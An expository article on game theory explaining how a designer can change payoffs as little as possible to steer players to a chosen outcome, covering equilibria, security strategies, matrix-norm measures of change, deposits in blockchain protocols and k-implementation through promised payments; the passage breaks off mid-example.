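# Changing payoffs as little as possible to steer players of a game to a chosen outcome

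## Games, equilibria and cautious choices

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. The participants are called players, and a player's payoff is a number that represents how much they value an outcome. Game theorists usually take the payoffs as given and study how sensible players will act. A designer who wants to steer a game instead starts with a chosen outcome and looks for the smallest change to the payoffs that will lead self-interested players to it. A tax on a polluting fuel and a bonus for finishing a shared project on time both work by changing payoffs in this way.

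The smallest change that works depends on how the players choose their actions. A player who trusts the others to act sensibly may need only a small change in payoffs, while one who prepares for the worst may need a much larger one. A game with two players and two actions is enough to show the difference.

### The payoff matrix and dominant strategies

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff for every player at every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing each other's choices. With two players the whole game fits in a table, the payoff matrix, where one player picks the row and the other picks the column. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player either cooperates or defects:

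| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player's payoff comes first in each cell. In their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) tell the same story about two internet users. Each can run a correct version of the network software, which slows down when traffic is heavy, or a defective version, which never does. If both run the correct version, their data takes 1 millisecond to arrive, and if both run the defective one, it takes 3. If only one runs the defective version, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds. One question they ask is which changes to the delays would leave the users' decisions the same, whereas steering a game means looking for changes that would alter those decisions.

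Payoffs measure how much a player wants an outcome, which need not be proportional to money. Their scale is a convention, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by 10, or adding 100 to each, leaves that player's preferences the same. So any statement about the size of a payoff change needs an agreed unit.

An action is a dominant strategy if it is at least as good for the player as any other whatever the opponents do, and sometimes better. It is strictly dominant if it is always better. Defection is strictly dominant in the table above, because it gives 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A player can work this out without predicting the opponent's choice or knowing the opponent's payoffs. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. To steer them to cooperation, the designer has to overcome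 defection's advantage of 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

Real people do not always follow this reasoning. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, trace the game to an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the Rand Corporation in January 1950 to show that the theory might predict behaviour badly. (Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners later.) In that experiment and many later ones, players often cooperated to some degree. Results about steering players assume that the players act on the payoffs in the table, so a designer dealing with people should expect some departures from the theory even where it makes a definite prediction.

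### Nash equilibrium

Most games have no dominant strategies, so the best choice for one player depends on what the others choose. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the others. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so no player gains by deviating alone. Holt and Roth suggest testing for an equilibrium by having all the players announce their plans at the same time and seeing whether anyone wants to change theirs.

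Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, because either player gains 2 by switching to defection. If only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 by switching. At mutual defection, a player who switches loses 1, so mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse. Randomising adds no further equilibria, since a player who sometimes cooperates would always do better by defecting instead.

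Other games have an equilibrium only when players randomise. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In every outcome the loser would have done better by showing the other side, so no pair of pure strategies (single actions played with certainty) is an equilibrium. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. If the column player shows heads with probability q, the row player expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. The row player has no reason to randomise unless these are equal, which happens only at q = 1/2. The same calculation holds for the column player, so in the only equilibrium both players show heads half the time.

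John Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof that is easier to picture. It uses a rule that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the actions that would do better against the others' current strategies. A theorem from topology guarantees that the rule leaves at least one combination unchanged. In that combination, no player can do better by switching to another action, so it is an equilibrium.

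Mixed equilibria are never strict, which is a weakness for a designer. A player who randomises between two actions must be indifferent between them, and so loses nothing by always playing just one of them.

### Zero-sum games and the security strategy

In a zero-sum game such as Matching Pennies, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a single matrix of the row player's payoffs describes both players' payoffs. Each player can reasonably expect the worst from the opponent. A player who does so picks the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, called the security strategy, maximin strategy or maxmin strategy. The payoff it guarantees is the player's security level.

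The definition applies to any game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator may get 0, while a defector always gets at least 1. A player who cooperates with probability p does worst against a defector, with an expected payoff of 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0. Defection is therefore the security strategy as well as the dominant one. A strictly dominant action is always the security strategy, because it gives a higher payoff than any alternative against every opposing action, and so also in the worst case.

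For zero-sum games John von Neumann proved in 1928 that caution and equilibrium lead to the same place. Write A for the row player's payoff matrix and x and y for the mixed strategies of the row and column players. The minimax theorem is then

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = v.

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee, the right side is the lowest payoff to which the column player can limit the row player, and their common value v is the value of the game. Shoham and Leyton-Brown derive this equality from Nash's existence theorem. Let v be the row player's payoff in any given equilibrium. It cannot be lower than the row player's security level, because the row player could then gain by switching to a security strategy. It also cannot be higher, because the column player's best response in a zero-sum game minimizes the row player's payoff,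 so the row player's equilibrium strategy guarantees v. The same argument applies to the column player. Every equilibrium therefore consists of security strategies, any pair of security strategies is an equilibrium, and each player's payoff is the same in all equilibria. In Matching Pennies, v is 0.

Outside zero-sum games, a player's security strategy can differ from their equilibrium strategy, and playing it sometimes means forgoing a much larger payoff. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example in which one action yields 100 or slightly less than 1, depending on what the opponent does, and the other yields 2 or 1 in the same two cases. The second action is the security strategy because its worst-case payoff is slightly higher, but it gives up 98 if the opponent makes the choice that would have yielded 100.

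Players can have good reasons to be cautious, according to Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. A player needs to know only their own payoffs to find a security strategy, and linear programming computes it efficiently, whereas nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding mixed equilibria in general two-player games. A security strategy also guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, while equilibrium play can do badly if the players have different equilibria in mind. The paper's main finding is that in some games two cautious players each get strictly more than they would in any Nash equilibrium. This can remain true after small changes to the payoffs if both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. Caution can therefore be sensible, and experience won't necessarily eliminate it, so a designer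 has reason to ask whether the players are cautious. If they are, each player's choice depends only on that player's own payoffs.

### Why a designer may want only one equilibrium

Suppose a designer wants both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate, and lowers the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 2:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
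| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now a strict equilibrium, since a player who deviates from it drops from 3 to 2. But mutual defection is still a strict equilibrium, so the game has become a coordination game, in which each player wants to do whatever the other does. In a third equilibrium, both players cooperate with probability 1/2 and expect 1.5 each. With three equilibria, the designer can't be sure that the players will choose the target, mutual cooperation.

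When a game has several equilibria, the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players should choose. Nash gave an example with two pure equilibria and remarked only that empirical tests showed a tendency towards one of them. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a unique equilibrium in *The Game Changer Problem* because, with several, an administrator who has changed the payoffs still cannot tell how the game will be played.

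The weaker demand has some merit when the designer can speak to the players and they believe what they hear, because the designer can then recommend mutual cooperation. As Holt and Roth point out, no player has a reason to depart from advice that forms an equilibrium so long as the others follow it. But in the table above, a player who cooperates while the opponent defects gets 0, and defection still guarantees 1. Defection therefore remains the security strategy, and a cautious player will ignore the recommendation.

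To remove the bad equilibrium, the designer can raise the row player's payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to 2, without changing the column player's payoffs. Cooperation now gives the row player 3 if the column player cooperates and 2 if not, while defection gives 2 and 1, so cooperation is strictly dominant for the row player. The column player has no dominant strategy, but can see that the row player will cooperate, and the only best response is to cooperate too. Mutual cooperation is therefore the unique equilibrium. However, it still depends on the column player's confidence that the row player will cooperate, and a cautious column player would still defect. Cooperation becomes strictly dominant for both players only if the designer makes the same change for the column player.

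| What the designer demands | Payoffs changed in the example | What the players must believe |
|---|---|---|
| The target is an equilibrium | 2 | That the other will play the target |
| The target is the unique equilibrium | 3 | That the other is rational and knows their own payoffs (column player only) |
| The target is strictly dominant for both | 4 | Nothing about the other |

Each demand implies the one above it. A stronger demand leaves fewer acceptable payoff tables, so the smallest sufficient change either stays the same or grows. The last row needs the word "strictly", as an example from Nash shows. Both players get 1 if both choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. The first action is dominant for each player, since it is never worse and sometimes better. But both choosing the second action is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone.

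Checking whether an equilibrium is unique is hard in general, which is one reason to require strict dominance even when uniqueness would be enough. Han and colleagues do this for games that are not zero-sum, and accept that the payoffs may change more than uniqueness requires. Their check is easier in two-player zero-sum games, where a pair of pure actions is the unique equilibrium exactly when it is a strict one. The designer then has to check only the target's row and column. The minimax theorem implies one direction of this equivalence, that a strict equilibrium is unique. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so if there were a second equilibrium, at least one player could switch to a different strategy from it against the opponent's original action and still be playing a best response, which strictness rules out.

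Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, are more sceptical about equilibrium. They regard the assumption that players will be in equilibrium as debatable, particularly when there are several equilibria, and prefer to assume only that players avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. This weaker assumption seems the sounder starting point for a designer who knows little about the players.

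### Changing a game and building one

Mechanism design is a well-developed economic theory of how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. It is related to the present problem and easy to confuse with it. A central body, such as a government or a seller, writes the rules from scratch, deciding what participants may do or report, who receives what, and who pays. The main difficulty is private information; an auctioneer, for example, does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder.

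Holt and Roth describe a working example, the National Resident Matching Program, a clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals. Applicants rank the posts they want. Only they know their true preferences, and the designers of the current procedure ensured that applicants do best by reporting them honestly. Before the clearinghouse, hospitals competed by hiring students earlier and earlier, sometimes well over a year before graduation. The clearinghouse remedied this by replacing the old game with a new one that had different actions.

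A designer who changes payoffs keeps the existing game's players and actions. In the basic version, everybody's payoffs are known, so the designer doesn't need to get players to reveal them. Monderer and Tennenholtz consider an outsider who cannot change the rules, such as a network manager who cannot simply replace the communication protocol, or a broker in somebody else's auction. This outsider can only offer the players extra money for particular outcomes, and relies on a reputation for keeping promises. Han and colleagues' designer can raise or lower any payoff, within a fixed list of permitted values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider could not cut the reward for defecting alone from 5 to 2, and would have to make cooperation more attractive instead.

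## Measuring the size of a payoff change

Counting the payoffs that a designer alters, as in the table of demands above, does not measure how much each one changes. Raising one payoff by 1,000 counts as a smaller change than raising two payoffs by 1 each. A designer who pays for every unit of change, or who cannot change any single payoff very much, needs a different measure. The choice of measure can determine which change is the smallest and whether making the chosen outcome the unique equilibrium requires a larger change than just making it an equilibrium.

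In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) define the designer's problem as finding, among all the payoff tables that lead the players to the target, the one that differs least from the original. The difference can be measured with any norm. A norm is a measure of size that is zero only if nothing changes, doubles if every change doubles, and never makes two changes together larger than the sum of their separate sizes.

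### Seven measures

For a player who picks the row, D is the matrix of changes to that player's payoffs, and d_ij is the change in row i and column j.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed entries | number of d_ij that are not 0 | Rules rewritten |
| L1 norm | sum of all ∣d_ij∣ | Total spending |
| Frobenius norm | √(sum of all d_ij²) | Total change, with extra weight on large changes |
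| Max norm | largest ∣d_ij∣ | Largest single change |
| Induced 1-norm | largest column sum of ∣d_ij∣ | Most change against any one opposing action |
| Induced infinity-norm | largest row sum of ∣d_ij∣ | Most change to any one of the player's own actions |
| Spectral norm | largest length of Dx, for x of length 1 | Most that D can stretch a vector |

Counting the changed entries suits a regulator who needs a separate vote for each change, though the count is not a norm because doubling a change doesn't affect it. The L1 norm is natural when a unit of payoff costs the same in every entry. The max norm is natural when a law caps every fine or when only small changes will escape notice. The Frobenius norm lies between the L1 and max norms, with one change of 2 weighing as much as four changes of 1.

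The entrywise norms (L1, Frobenius and max) treat the matrix as a list of numbers. The last three rows of the table are induced norms, which measure how much the matrix can stretch a vector. If the vector is the opponent's mixed strategy y, then Dy lists the changes in the expected payoffs of the player's actions. The induced 1-norm is the most that these expected payoffs can change in total, whatever the opponent does. It equals the largest column sum of absolute values, because the total change is largest when the opponent always plays the same action. The spectral norm uses Euclidean length and has no comparably simple meaning for a designer, but it is useful in proofs.

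In this literature, ‖D‖₁ can mean either the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of all entries) or the induced 1-norm (the largest sum of absolute values in any column). The induced 1-norm and the induced ∞-norm (the largest such sum in any row) also swap roles when the player picks columns instead of rows.

The measures are always close to each other in a two-by-two table, but they can differ widely in a large one. If a designer changes every payoff in a 100-by-100 table by 0.01, the max norm is 0.01, the Frobenius norm is 1 and the L1 norm is 100.

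None of the measures distinguishes a change that affects behaviour from one that doesn't. Suppose the designer gives the row player of the Prisoner's Dilemma an extra 100 whenever the column player cooperates. The L1 norm of this change is 200, but the difference between the row player's payoffs from cooperating and defecting stays the same. A designer looking for the smallest change would never make such a payment, but two given games can be far apart by these measures even if people play them similarly.

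### The least change that settles one comparison

Suppose the designer wants action i to beat action k by at least ε when the opponent plays action j. If the original payoffs are a_ij and a_kj, action i has a shortfall of

s = a_kj − a_ij + ε.

If s is zero or negative, the designer has nothing to do. Otherwise the change must satisfy

d_ij − d_kj ≥ s.

This constraint is a single linear inequality in two payoff entries. The designer can raise the payoff of action i by s, lower the payoff of action k by s, or split s between the two. The L1 norm of the change is s in every case. Splitting the change evenly reduces the max norm from s to s/2 and the Frobenius norm from s to √(s²/4 + s²/4) = s/√2.

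To see that nothing cheaper will do, write C for the matrix with 1 in position (i, j), −1 in position (k, j) and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each entry of C by the matching entry of D and adding up gives d_ij − d_kj. Every norm has a dual norm, which for C is the largest value this sum can take when D has size at most 1. A change of size t can therefore close a shortfall of at most t times the dual norm of C, so

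least change = s / (dual norm of C).

The dual of the L1 norm is the max norm, which is 1 for C, so the smallest payoff change measured in the L1 norm equals the full shortfall. The Frobenius norm is its own dual and is √2 for C, so the smallest change in that norm is the shortfall divided by √2. The dual of the max norm is the L1 norm, which is 2 for C, so the smallest change in the max norm is half the shortfall.

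Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, use the general form of this result, a 1999 theorem of Mangasarian's about the distance from a point to a hyperplane in any norm. They measure how far an observed decision, such as a factory's production plan, lies from one that would be optimal for some objective. The same geometry applies to payoff changes, where the original payoff table is a point, the acceptable tables lie on the far side of a flat boundary, and the designer wants the nearest point on that boundary. Their formulas also show which entries to change. Under L1 the whole change can go on one entry with the largest coefficient, while under the max norm every entry with a nonzero coefficient moves by the same amount. A comparison of two payoffs has coefficients 1 and −1, so raising one payoff and lowering the other by the same amount gives the smallest change under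 L1, the max norm and the Frobenius norm.

The induced norms follow the same pattern for a single comparison. The two entries are in the same column but different rows, so the induced 1-norm adds them and gives the full shortfall s, while the induced infinity-norm counts only the larger and gives s/2. The spectral norm gives s/√2.

When the target action has several rivals, its payoff against a given opposing action enters the comparison with each of them, so raising that payoff once helps with all of them. If three rivals are each ahead by 2, the designer can raise the target's payoff by 2, a change with an L1 norm of 2, whereas lowering the three rivals' payoffs instead would give an L1 norm of 6. The smallest possible max norm is still 1, but all four payoffs have to change to achieve it. The Frobenius norm is smallest, at √3 or about 1.73, when the target's payoff rises by 1.5 and each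 rival's falls by 0.5.

### Why the designer needs a margin

If the designer makes up a shortfall of 2 with a change of exactly 2, the two actions tie, and the player has no reason to choose the target over the other. Any change larger than 2 works, so 2 is a lower limit that no working change reaches. Monderer and Tennenholtz define the price of steering players as a limit of this kind, and call a set of promises ε-optimal if it costs at most ε more than the limit.

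Wu and colleagues deal with the problem by fixing a margin ε in advance and requiring every action outside the target to be worse by at least ε, not just worse. Payoff tables on the boundary then satisfy the constraints, so a smallest change can exist, and an optimisation program can look for it. The margin makes the required change only slightly larger, adding ε in L1 for each separate shortfall.

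A margin also protects the target against mistakes in the payoffs. Balcan and Braverman (2018), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, point out that the payoffs in a model are usually estimates, as when two companies' profits depend on a future oil price. If each payoff may be off by 0.05, a comparison between two actions may be off by 0.1, because one payoff can be too high and the other too low. So a margin of ε protects the target against errors smaller than ε/2 in each payoff. This is the same factor of 2 as in the max-norm calculation.

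### Making cooperation dominant for one player

In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player's shortfalls are 2 + ε against a cooperator and 1 + ε against a defector. The designer could raise the payoffs for cooperation by these amounts, or raise them by half as much and lower the payoffs for defection by the other half. The figures below are the limits as ε goes to 0.

| Measure | Raise cooperation by 2 and 1 | Raise cooperation and lower defection, each by 1 and 0.5 |
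|---|---|---|
| Changed entries | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | 3 | 3 |
| Frobenius | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| Max | 2 | 1 |
| Induced 1-norm | 2 | 2 |
| Induced infinity-norm | 3 | 1.5 |
| Spectral | 2.24 | 1.58 |

The even split is the smallest possible change in all six norms. The two comparisons involve different entries, so the L1 size is the sum of the shortfalls, 2 + 1 = 3. In the max norm, the first comparison needs changes of 1 and the second needs changes of 0.5, so the size is the larger of the two, 1. In the Frobenius norm, the size is √(2²/2 + 1²/2) = √2.5 ≈ 1.58.

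The changes in the first column must total at least 2 and those in the second at least 1. The induced 1-norm is the largest column total, so it is at least 2. The induced infinity-norm is the largest row total. The two rows together must total at least 3, so this norm is at least 1.5.

The spectral norm of D must be at least √5/√2, or about 1.58, because D can stretch a vector by no more than its spectral norm. Multiplying D on the left by the vector (1, −1), which has length √2, subtracts the second row from the first. The result must have entries of at least 2 and 1, so its length is at least √5. The even split achieves this minimum because one of its rows is a multiple of the other, and the spectral and Frobenius norms of such a matrix are equal.

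A margin of 0.1 raises the minimum size of the change from 3 to 3.2 in the L1 norm and from 1 to 1.05 in the max-norm. For the column player, the minimum sizes are the same, except that the induced 1-norm becomes 1.5 and the induced infinity-norm becomes 2.

The even split does worse only when measured by the number of changed entries. A designer for whom each changed entry is a burden is better off raising the payoffs for cooperation and leaving those for defection unchanged.

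### Steering both players

For both players together, the L1 norm of the change is the sum of the absolute changes to all entries in their two payoff matrices, and the max norm is the largest absolute change to any entry in either matrix.

| What the designer demands of mutual cooperation | L1 cost | Max-norm cost |
|---|---|---|
| It is an equilibrium | 4 | 1 |
| It is the unique equilibrium | 5 | 1 |
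| Cooperation is dominant for both | 6 | 1 |

Each player gains 2 by deviating from mutual cooperation. Closing both gaps costs 4 in L1, and exactly 4 is enough if the designer accepts a tie. (The earlier example, which cut the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 2, cost 6 because it left each player a margin of 1.)

To make mutual cooperation the unique equilibrium, the designer must also stop mutual defection from being an equilibrium, so at least one player must gain by leaving it. Defection is better by 1 against a defector, so reversing this for one player takes a change of just over 1, which brings the total to 5. That total is enough, because a change of just over 3 makes cooperation strictly dominant for the row player, and the column player then only needs to prefer cooperating with a cooperator, which takes just over 2. Making cooperation dominant for both takes 3 per player, or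 6 in total.

In the max norm, even the weakest demand requires changes of 1, which raise the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 and lower the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 4. Also making cooperation match defection against a defector doesn't increase this size, since closing that shortfall of 1 takes changes of only 0.5. Balcan and Braverman prove a general result that gives the same lower limit. If no payoff moves by more than t, every equilibrium of the new game uses only actions that were within 2t of the best response in the old one. Cooperating with a cooperator is 2 short of the best response, so t must be at least 1.

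In this game, a designer who cares only about the largest single change might as well make cooperation dominant, but that depends on the payoffs. If cooperating against a defector gave −5 instead of 0, it would give 6 less than defecting. Making mutual cooperation an equilibrium would still require a change of 1 in the max norm, but making it the unique equilibrium or making cooperation dominant for both players would require 3. In the L1 norm, the three goals would require changes of 4, 10 and 16, respectively. A designer with a fixed budget can use the same calculations to find out how much it can achieve, as in models of security and deception.

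### One-time costs and realised payments

All these norms compare two whole payoff tables. They are the right measure when the designer pays for the change before anyone plays, for instance by rebuilding a road or reprogramming a system. If the designer instead changes payoffs by promising money, they pay only what they promised for the outcome the players reach. This realised payment can differ greatly from the modification cost.

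The designer can make cooperation dominant for both players with rewards alone, fines alone, or an even split of the two. In the limit, each method changes the payoffs by 6 in the L1 norm, but the designer pays different amounts. With rewards alone, the designer pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation, or 4 in total. With an even split, the total is 2. With fines alone, the designer pays nothing, because nobody defects and no fines are due. If the players play the game 100 times, the L1 size of the change is still 6, but the designer pays 400 with rewards alone.

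Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which even rewards cost nothing. Two users each choose a fast or a slow service provider. A user alone gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one, and users who share a provider each get half of that amount. The designer wants them to choose different providers, so it promises to pay the first user 10 if both choose the fast one and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is then dominant for the first user and the slow one for the second, so they choose different providers and the designer pays nothing.

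The L1 cost of those promises is 20 and the realised payment is 0. Promises of 1 and 4 would have been enough, since these are the only shortfalls, but a designer who expects to pay nothing has little reason to promise less. The next section gives a simple formula for the cheapest promise for a single target. If the target is a set of outcomes, the designer may not know which of them the players will reach. Monderer and Tennenholtz, like *Game Implementation* (2022), therefore use the largest total payment at any outcome the players could reach without playing dominated strategies.

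Keeping promised payments small is sensible even when the designer expects to pay nothing, because a player's mistake can trigger a payment. If the second user picks the fast provider by mistake 5% of the time, a promise of 10 costs the designer 0.5 on average, while a promise of 1 costs 0.05.

### Deposits in secure protocols

The size of the promised sums matters more when the players have to put up the money themselves. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) studies games in which every player first pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money by fixed rules. After play, the contract receives a signal about what happened, which may be wrong, and repays the players based on this signal.

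One of Schwartzbach's examples is an online sale in which the buyer should pay 100 for an item worth 50 to the seller. If there is a dispute, an outside source reports who cheated and is wrong 10% of the time. For cheating to cost at least 100, the buyer must deposit 225 and the seller about 56. If the source never erred, the deposits would be 200 and 50. They grow without limit as the error rate approaches one half.

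Comparing a single way of cheating with honest play explains this pattern. The payments affect a player's choice only through how much cheating changes the probability of each signal. The absolute values of these changes add up to at most 2, and to less if the signal is unreliable. To leave a cheat worse off by δ, at least one payment must therefore be at least half the sum of δ and the original gain from cheating, and larger if the signal is unreliable.

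Schwartzbach uses matrix norms to handle all the comparisons at once. The security requirement involves a product of three matrices. One lists the comparisons, with a single 1 and a single −1 in each row, another contains the payments, and the third contains the signal probabilities. An induced norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, so dividing by the norms of the two known matrices should bound the payments from below. The max norm, which measures the largest payment, lacks this property, so the proof uses the spectral norm. With n players and s possible signals, the largest deposit is at least a constant that depends on the game, plus a term proportional to δ√n/s.

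The growth in δ is the most dependable part of the result because it also follows from a single comparison. The rest is looser. As Schwartzbach notes, the norm argument alone gives a positive bound even for a game that is already secure and needs no deposits, and the game-dependent constant is meant to correct this.

The bound can also be far below what players actually deposit. Schwartzbach applies the scheme to secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from their private data without revealing it to each other. There the number of signals is 2n + 1, so the δ term shrinks as more parties join, but the deposit doesn't. The deposit is roughly the gain from cheating plus δ, divided by the probability of catching a cheat, so a one-in-ten chance of detection makes it ten times what it would be if detection were certain. Honest parties get their deposits back in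 full but can't use the money in the meantime.

### How much change an equilibrium survives

A designer who has reached the target may also want to know how large a further payoff change would undo the result. The max norm measures this well for a strict equilibrium in a finite game. Each player has finitely many alternatives, so there is a smallest loss from deviating, and the equilibrium survives if every payoff changes by less than half that loss.

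The answer is different in continuous games, where players choose quantities such as prices. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that a payoff change can destroy any equilibrium even when the largest difference between old and new payoffs is arbitrarily small. In the simplest case of the construction, one player chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and receives x, so the best choice is 1. Subtracting h·exp(2(x − 1)/h) from the payoff, where h is a small positive number, lowers no payoff by more than h. But it changes the slope of the payoff at x = 1 from 1 to −1, so the player does better by choosing slightly less than 1. This is possible because there are alternatives arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, with payoffs arbitrarily close to the equilibrium payoff, which leaves no positive margin between them.

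Lotidis and colleagues therefore compare the gradients of the payoffs, the rates at which each player's payoff changes with that player's own action. In the example, the gradient at x = 1 changes by 2 however small h is, so the altered game no longer counts as close to the original. Under this measure, an equilibrium survives all sufficiently small changes exactly when every move away from it lowers payoff at a positive rate. The choice x = 1 in the original game meets this condition, but a smooth peak in the middle of the range does not, because the slope there is zero and a slight tilt shifts the peak.

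Their criterion is strict because it requires the equilibrium to stay at exactly the same point. With h = 0.01, the player in the example moves only from 1 to about 0.997, which many designers would accept. For finite games, Lotidis and colleagues confirm that the largest payoff difference (the max norm) is a valid measure of robustness, so a designer working with a payoff table can rely on it.

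## Promised payments that need not be paid

Monderer and Tennenholtz's theory of k-implementation is about the difference between what a designer promises to pay and what it ends up paying. The number k is the most the designer will have to pay.

The outsider promises each player i a payment V_i(x) of zero or more at each outcome x, so the players act on U_i(x) + V_i(x), where U_i(x) is the original payoff. Promises implement a set of target outcomes if every combination of undominated strategies in the new game lies in that set. The price of the set is the lowest limit on total payments that the outsider can guarantee while implementing the set.

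### Two promises that settle a game

The example of the two service providers starts from these payoffs:

| | Second user: fast | Second user: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **First user: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **First user: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Neither user has a dominant strategy, because each wants the provider that the other leaves free. The game has two pure equilibria, and users who cannot talk to each other may well collide. The designer's two promises of 10 raise the first user's payoff if both choose fast and the second user's if both choose slow:

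| | Second user: fast | Second user: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **First user: fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **First user: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

The first user does better with fast whatever the second user chooses. Fast gives the first user 13 instead of 4 if the second chooses fast, and 6 instead of 2 if the second chooses slow. The second user does better with slow, which gives 4 instead of 3 if the first chooses fast, and 12 instead of 6 if the first chooses slow. So the first user picks fast, the second picks slow, and neither promised payment has to be made.

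In *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) compare such promises to insurance. The first user's only reason to avoid the fast provider was the risk of having to share it, and the promised payment would more than cover the loss from sharing.

### The price of a single target

For a finite game in which every player has at least two strategies, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the price of a single outcome z is

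k(z) = sum over players i of max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, z₋ᵢ) − U_i(z)],

where z₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions at the target. In words, the designer adds up the most that each player could gain by deviating alone from the target.

To see that nothing less will do, suppose some promises make z the only outcome left. Then z_i is player i's only undominated strategy. In a finite game some undominated strategy dominates each dominated one, so z_i must dominate all of player i's other strategies. In particular, it does at least as well as any x_i when everyone else plays the target:

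U_i(z) + V_i(z) ≥ U_i(x_i, z₋ᵢ) + V_i(x_i, z₋ᵢ) ≥ U_i(x_i, z₋ᵢ).

The second inequality holds because promises are never negative. So V_i(z) is at least player i's largest gain from deviating, and the total payment is at least the sum of these gains.

The designer can also achieve this sum. At z, each player gets a promise of exactly their largest gain. For every other combination of the opponents' actions, the designer promises player i enough for playing z_i to make it strictly better than anything else, and promises nothing for any other action. Then z_i at worst ties when the others play the target and wins in all other cases, so it is dominant. The players reach z, and none of the larger promises falls due. (The published proof has a misprint here: it calculates the promises away from the target from the gains at the target, when it needs the gains against the opponents' actual actions.)

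The condition about two strategies ensures that this strict win can come at an outcome where the promise is free. The proof also relies on the game being finite. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player may name any number strictly between 0 and 1 and receive it, or take an action z that yields 0.5 or 10, depending on the opponent. Every number is dominated by a larger one, so z is the only undominated action. But z is not dominant, because naming 0.9 is better when z yields 0.5. The formula also holds in infinite games if the payoffs are continuous and the strategy sets are compact, which rules out ranges that exclude their endpoints, like this one.

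An outcome has a price of zero exactly when no player can gain by deviating from it alone. So an outcome costs nothing exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium. The formula gives these prices for the service providers and for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Target | First player's gain from deviating | Second player's gain from deviating | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user fast, the other slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
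| Both users fast | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both users slow | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Both prisoners defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both prisoners cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 |

By the formula, achieving mutual cooperation through promises costs at least 4, which is what steering with rewards alone cost earlier. Those rewards are 2 for each player if both cooperate, and slightly more than 1 for a player who cooperates while the other defects.

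At exactly this price, cooperating and defecting tie against a cooperator, and the new game also has an equilibrium in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Adding the margin ε to each payment removes that equilibrium and raises the total to 4 + 2ε. Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016) point out in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* that the margin can be as small as the designer likes, so the price is the same for strict dominance.

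### Whether steering is worth the price

Eidenbenz and colleagues measure the benefit of promises by what they call leverage, the rise in the players' total original payoff minus the designer's payment. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation raises the total from 2 to 6 and the designer pays 4, so the leverage is zero and a designer who values the players' payoffs as much as money only breaks even.

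Promises that need not be paid are more attractive, especially in computer networks, where payments are cumbersome to arrange. Moscibroda and Schmid took up the idea for that setting in *On Mechanism Design Without Payments for Throughput Maximization*. But the corollary applies to every equilibrium, so players can also be steered to a bad one without any payment. Eidenbenz and colleagues illustrate this with two prisoners who may stay silent, testify against each other or confess. Without promises, both testify and each serves three years. The police chief then offers two years off to a prisoner who confesses while the other testifies, and freedom plus a share of the loot to one who confesses while the other stays silent. Confessing is now the dominant strategy, so both confess. Each serves four years, and the chief owes nothing because neither offer applies when both confess.

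### When several outcomes are acceptable

A designer who would accept any of several outcomes may pay much less than the price of the cheapest one. Suppose the designer wants the row player to choose A or B rather than X or Y, and doesn't mind what the column player does:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9, 0 | 1, 10 |
| **B** | 1, 10 | 9, 0 |
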